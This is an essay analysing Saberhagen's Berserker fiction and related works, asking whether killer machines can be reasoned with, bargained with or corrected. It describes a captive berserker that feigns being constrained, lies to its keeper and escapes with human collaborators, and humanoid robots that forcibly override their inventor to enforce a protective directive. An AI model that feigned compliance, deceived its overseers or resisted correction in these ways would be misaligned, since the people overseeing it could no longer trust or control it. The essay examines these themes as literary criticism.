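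The berserker also seems to have judged Herron without the most important piece of evidence, since it gives no sign of having noticed the lifeboat. Small lights in its lenses flicker in time with his pulse, as if it were a lie detector, yet it believes it is sending out a missionary for death. Once alone, Herron puts the dead crewmen in a freezer and reads them the burial services of four traditions. Then he tears his painting from the easel and shouts in what he supposes is the berserker's direction: "I can change. I am alive."

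His voice breaks as he shouts it, and Saberhagen doesn't show whether he ever paints well again. But he has already sent the girl away in the boat, so he can cite an action as well as a promise.

### Compassion or the benefits of war?

Critics have drawn two rather different morals from the series, although Saberhagen denied that he was teaching any. Skulls in the Stars finds the first collection optimistic at heart, because human bravery, ingenuity, compassion and selflessness are a match for the machines. Hornfischer (1984) subtitled *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker Saga*, an essay in a Colgate University magazine, "A Eulogy to Life". "Eulogy" suits the stories because people in them usually speak up for life after much of it has been lost.

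The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction identifies a harsher theme, that humans thrive on challenge and the berserker threat has stimulated progress. The preface to *Stone Place* supports this, since its "jewels of life" become "supremely men" by rising to the greatest challenges. The cheering crowds and Karlsen, whom the official cast list calls "the saintly warrior", also fit the theme. So does the method of flying in *Wings Out of Shadow*, an advance humans were unlikely to make in peacetime.

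Even *Patron of the Arts* partly supports this reading. The prospect of dying stirs up "some kind of life" in Herron, who at first thinks his picture of the berserker may be good. Without the attack, he would have gone on to another planet, as bored and contemptuous as before.

The evidence better supports the Encyclopedia's reading of what wins battles. Karlsen needs a fleet, and Domingo needs a warship and an obsession. Herron's kindness leaves the berserker undamaged, and it goes off to kill other people. The Third Historian may count tenderness among life's weapons, but in Herron's case it only rescues one girl and perhaps Herron himself.

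A Baltimore Evening Sun review, quoted on Saberhagen's website, likens the stories to *The Red Badge of Courage* and *All Quiet on the Western Front*. Both novels are about how battle affects the young men who fight, and neither much supports the idea that war improves people. War does similar damage to Saberhagen's characters. It ruins the pilots in *Wings Out of Shadow*, and Domingo's single-mindedness makes him a better hunter but useless to everyone else.

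The claim about progress also fits badly with Saberhagen's account of life before the war. According to his series summary, humanity had already unified Earth's government, settled new worlds and eliminated poverty when the first berserker arrived. Much of what people invent afterwards helps them survive. The *Frans Hals* is carrying Earth's great paintings away from the people who used to look at them because the fighting has come too close.

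## Can a berserker be reasoned with or corrected?

The berserker that talked with Piers Herron understood what he said about life and death well enough to ask sensible questions. But it used his answers to serve the purpose its makers had given it long before, which his arguments could not change.

Besides arguing with berserkers, people in the stories make deals with them. A deal depends on the machine needing something, and it doesn't change the machine's purpose. People also try to make berserkers follow someone else's orders, whether or not the machines would have agreed. One novel raises the possibility of converting a berserker so that it no longer wants to kill.

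### A dying man's errand

In *The Peacemaker*, first published as *The Life Hater* in August 1964, a dying man goes up to negotiate with a newly arrived berserker because he has nothing to lose. In the summary on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, the machine demands some of his flesh so it can make a disease that will kill everyone on his planet. He gives it a piece of one of the tumours that have spread to his skin. The berserker infects him with the finished germ and releases him on the planet, not realising that it has only cured his cancer.

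The cure can be explained as a sampling error. The berserker was trying to make a germ that would destroy human cells, and presumably designed it to attack the cells it had. Those cells were cancerous, so the germ killed the tumours and spared the rest of the man. The machine's biology was excellent, and its basic command was working normally.

He doesn't persuade the berserker of anything. It cooperates only because a man carrying a plague would be useful to it, and it believes to the end that it is killing his planet. Whether he chose the tumour as a trick affects how much credit he deserves, but either way the good result comes from the machine's mistake.

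Saberhagen also treated the cure as a fluke. In the 1967 collection, the story comes directly before *Stone Place*, according to the contents list in *Books : reviews*. The Third Historian's preface to *Stone Place*, which Saberhagen posted on his website, begins, "For most men the war brought no miracles of healing".

### Sabel's bargain

Georgicus Sabel, the scientist in *Some Events At the Templar Radiant* (1979), wants information from a berserker rather than peace. He studies the Radiant, a point of light that pushes everything away from itself at the centre of a huge hollow fortress. Berserkers once occupied the fortress for several hundred years, leaving a gap in the observations of the Radiant. Sabel hopes to fill it with anything a berserker may have recorded in the Radiant's light.

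Sabel has found a wrecked berserker and carried most of its brain to his laboratory. Saberhagen writes that no one can torture a machine into compliance, even in theory, and that the largest computer in the human universe could not decode the berserker's memory before the universe ended. The Guardians, the Templars who study berserkers, won't share what they know. Sabel suspects them of using pick-axe methods, but when he wants data from a computer, he tells himself, "I communicate with it instead."

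The berserker offers to trade "certain classes of information" for lives it can destroy. Sabel expected this and has a cage of laboratory animals in the next room. He brings in an animal, but the machine wants a human. When he says that is utterly impossible, it replies that giving him information is utterly impossible too.

Sabel keeps the machine talking so that his instruments can record how its brain works, and he switches it off once he has enough readings. He doesn't need the deal to succeed. He is somewhat less principled than he sounds, since he reflects that he might have tried to find a way to offer it a life if he had thought of no other method.

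Sabel's computer works out from the readings how to disable the basic command. He must make a small cylinder of a caesium compound, less than six centimetres long, and connect it across two points in the berserker's arming mechanism. This will suspend the command for one half-life of the isotope caesium-137, which is thirty years. A half-life is the time in which half the atoms in a radioactive sample decay, so presumably the device fails once less than half the caesium remains. Sabel doesn't read all the details at once, because he is too busy looking up the half-life and celebrating.

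To fit the cylinder, Sabel has to take the brain back to its body, reconnect it and give it power, which is about all a trapped berserker could want. The computer based these instructions on his measurements of the berserker. Sabel assumes it knew he was probing it, but thinks it could do nothing about the probes. Saberhagen doesn't suggest that it tampered with the result, but Sabel never considers the possibility.

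### What the machine got

When Sabel switches the berserker on again, it announces in a cracked version of his own voice, "Now I am constrained." Almost at once he hears grinding under the rock. The berserker tells him that it is trying to restart its internal power supply, and it stops when he orders it to. Then it fills his recorder with what turns out to be nonsense. Sabel remembers telling it what input the recorder needed, but not ordering it to supply that input. He calls this a bad mistake to make with any machine.

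Sabel has to get rid of the recording before an official inspection, so he hides it behind a ventilation grille in the apartment of Greta Thamar, a dancer he has slept with. The Guardians find it, recognise signs of a berserker's coding and arrest her. They extract her memories, a procedure that damages the mind, at least temporarily. Her new roommate kills herself before the Guardians can question her. Sabel had refused to give the berserker a human life, but he lets someone else suffer for his research, telling himself that coming forward would be pointless.

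On his next visit, Sabel orders the machine to give him the information in a form he can understand, and it does. One scene shows a beautiful woman raising her arms to the Radiant. The berserker identifies her as Helen Dardan, the queen whom Sabel's religious order honours. It says it was sent to kill her but became trapped, and that she may still be alive in suspended animation nearby. Sabel looks at his recorder and for a moment can't remember why he brought it.

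Sabel follows the berserker's directions, finds a capsule and wakes the woman inside. She won't speak, but she seduces him and makes it clear that he must bring no one else. He learns that the berserker lied only when he plays the recording in his laboratory, too late for the discovery to help him. The berserker had dated the scene to five centuries ago. But the Radiant's light, Sabel's speciality, changes over time, and his computer matches the light in the picture to a reading from 38 days earlier.

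The woman is Helen Nadrad, who belongs to a group of goodlife. They put her in the capsule to keep Sabel busy while they freed the berserker. It had called them using power that Sabel supplied. They had also given Greta her new roommate. The group's leader, Joro, is explaining this to Sabel when the Guardians arrive and stun everyone in the shelter. Only Sabel understands the danger, but he can hardly move his mouth. He manages to tell the Guardians to draw their weapons, but when their officer asks why, Sabel can already hear the berserker coming through the rock.

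Sabel has received some pictures and a false queen in return for helping the berserker, which now has its brain back, a working power supply and its freedom.

### Could Sabel have known?

Saberhagen leaves it unclear whether the caesium device ever worked. By the end it is in Joro's pocket, with a cut wire sticking out. If the goodlife removed it before Sabel's second visit, the lie about Helen came from a berserker with its command restored. But the goodlife came because the berserker had called them. If it called from the rock, the device was still in place. It might conceivably have called from the laboratory, where it also had power, although Sabel had surrounded it with defensive fields.

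Sabel's only evidence of success is that the machine tells him it is constrained and stops working on its power supply when he orders it to. A berserker could do both while pretending. Sabel even notices that it sounds exactly as certain as it did in the laboratory, when it told him the opposite. The computer had promised only to disable the command to kill, and he assumed that obedience and truthfulness would follow.

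In their conversation, the berserker finds an argument that changes Sabel's purpose, while nothing he says has a comparable effect on it. At first, Sabel cares more about the Radiant than about anything else, including Greta. After the berserker mentions Helen, he twice forgets what his recorder is for. He starts to wonder whether people would forgive the man who brought the queen back to life, even for goodlife work.

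Some bargains with berserkers turn out better. In *Without a Thought*, the machine offers Murray a game and extra time, and he gets both. Greenleaf, the collaborator in *Wings Out of Shadow*, says he has seen berserkers give good servants the quick death they were promised. He also serves under threat. In the Baen Books text, a machine reminds him that failure "will bring unpleasant stimuli", and he humbly answers, "I will remember, sir."

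These deals last as long as the berserker needs something it can't get more easily by killing. The cover copy for Saberhagen's *The Ultimate Enemy* (1979), the collection that includes Sabel's story, describes the machines as "capable of any treachery". But they don't always have to be treacherous, since a promise that keeps a servant working can serve the basic command as well as a lie. Sabel was safest in the laboratory, where he could cut the machine's power whenever he liked. Once he attached a power supply to it and left it alone in the rock, he had nothing to bargain with.

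Damage doesn't make a berserker more willing to compromise, either. TV Tropes describes a disabled machine in the novel *Berserker's Planet* that secretly controls a cult whose fighters kill one another in tournaments. The machine can no longer destroy a planet, so it gets people to do some of the killing.

### Taking over the machine

In Larry Niven's *A Teardrop Falls*, the hero, a human who exists inside a computer, takes control of a berserker without persuading it. According to TV Tropes, he uploads himself into the berserker and takes over two of its three redundant brains, keeping the third for reference. With two votes out of three, he can make the berserker do what he wants.

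Engineers use this kind of redundancy so that two sound units can outvote a faulty one. Niven's hero exploits it by capturing two of the berserker's three brains, which can then outvote the third. This corrects the machine's behaviour only for as long as he keeps his majority, and the third brain may want to kill as much as ever.

*Sign of the Wolf* (Saberhagen, 1965) shows that a machine is much easier to direct when its orders are incomplete. Duncan, a young herdsman, has lost his contest with a wolf and stands in a cave before a machine he takes for a god. He begs it to destroy the wolf. "Term wolf questioned," it replies. He cries that he means the killer, that destroying the killer is the only wish he can make, and runs away weeping. Meanwhile, a berserker in space recognises a trap and recalls its scout machines.

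Duncan was frightened and thinking about his sheep, but his second answer to the machine in the cave describes the enemy above the planet far better than his first did. The machine is evidently a weapon that can threaten a berserker, and he succeeds because it doesn't know a word and asks him to explain it. A berserker's basic command, to destroy all life, leaves much less room for such a question. A berserker may have to decide whether a painting is alive, as Herron's captor did, but it doesn't need someone like Duncan to tell it what to attack.

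*Mr. Jester* (January 1966) goes further, because in it a berserker acquires a new purpose after meeting a comedian. Skulls in the Stars describes one story in the first collection as "basically, a comedy", and it is probably this one. A berserker's purpose can therefore change in Saberhagen's universe, at least when he is writing comedy.

### A saint and a berserker

Saberhagen (1969) took up the idea again in a religious setting in *Brother Assassin*. The novel takes place on Sirgol, the only planet in the galaxy where time travel is possible. The humans there have fought the berserkers to a standstill in the present, so the machines attack the planet's past. In the third part, *Brother Berserker*, which had appeared in *Worlds of If* in November 1967, a saintly man treats a berserker as a brother.

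Treating a machine as a brother is different from arguing with it, since losing an argument would only leave it a machine with a different opinion. A machine that truly became someone's brother would be alive, or close to it, and therefore a target of its own basic command to destroy life. It could hardly keep obeying that command without destroying itself.

The idea fits the way Saberhagen usually separates people from berserkers. The captive in *Goodlife* and Herron can both change, and Herron connects this with being alive. If the ability to change is a sign of life, a berserker that truly changed its purpose would no longer be entirely a machine.

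If a berserker began to spare people, the Builders would have considered it faulty, whatever the reason, while a friar might call the same change a miracle. Anyone facing the machine would have Sabel's problem, since a berserker that had found mercy and one that was pretending might behave the same way for quite a while. But if kindness could change even one of them, the usual human policy of destroying berserkers on sight would look less obviously right, though it would still be the safest policy for anyone who met one.

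### Would a kinder command be safe?

Changing a machine's command helps only if the new command is better. TV Tropes lists Saberhagen's *The Bad Machines* (1996) as a crossover between the berserkers and Jack Williamson's humanoids, robots whose prime directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. That directive is a famous example of a kinder command, but the title could describe the humanoids as well as the berserkers.

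Williamson introduced the humanoids in *With Folded Hands* (1947), and they are terrifying because they take their directive to guard people seriously. Almost anything a person enjoys may be dangerous, so they forbid it. Their inventor regrets making them and tries to stop them, but he can't get past the defences he built to protect their controls from interference. The humanoids then operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented. They can't be argued out of guarding people, and they treat a person's objections as something to cure.

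A humanoid would keep the inventor comfortable where a berserker would kill him, so a mistake in the humanoids' kinder command is less deadly. It is no easier to correct, though, because the inventor could not turn off his machines any more than the Builders could turn off theirs.

Instructions can also be badly worded when the intention is good. Sabel got a useless recording because he mentioned a requirement but forgot to make it an order. Duncan's wish to destroy "the killer" happened to suit his planet's needs because a berserker was nearby. But Duncan had come to the cave wanting something killed, and a machine that took "killer" strictly might eventually have targeted herdsmen.

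One way round this would be to give a machine a very narrow target. Shortly before the berserkers wiped them out, the Red Race built Qwib-qwib, a berserker meant to fight other berserkers. In Roger Zelazny's story *Itself Surprised*, people discover it inactive, long after its makers have died. Even a weapon made only to destroy berserkers might not keep everyone else safe, because the Builders had made their berserkers only to destroy the Red Race.
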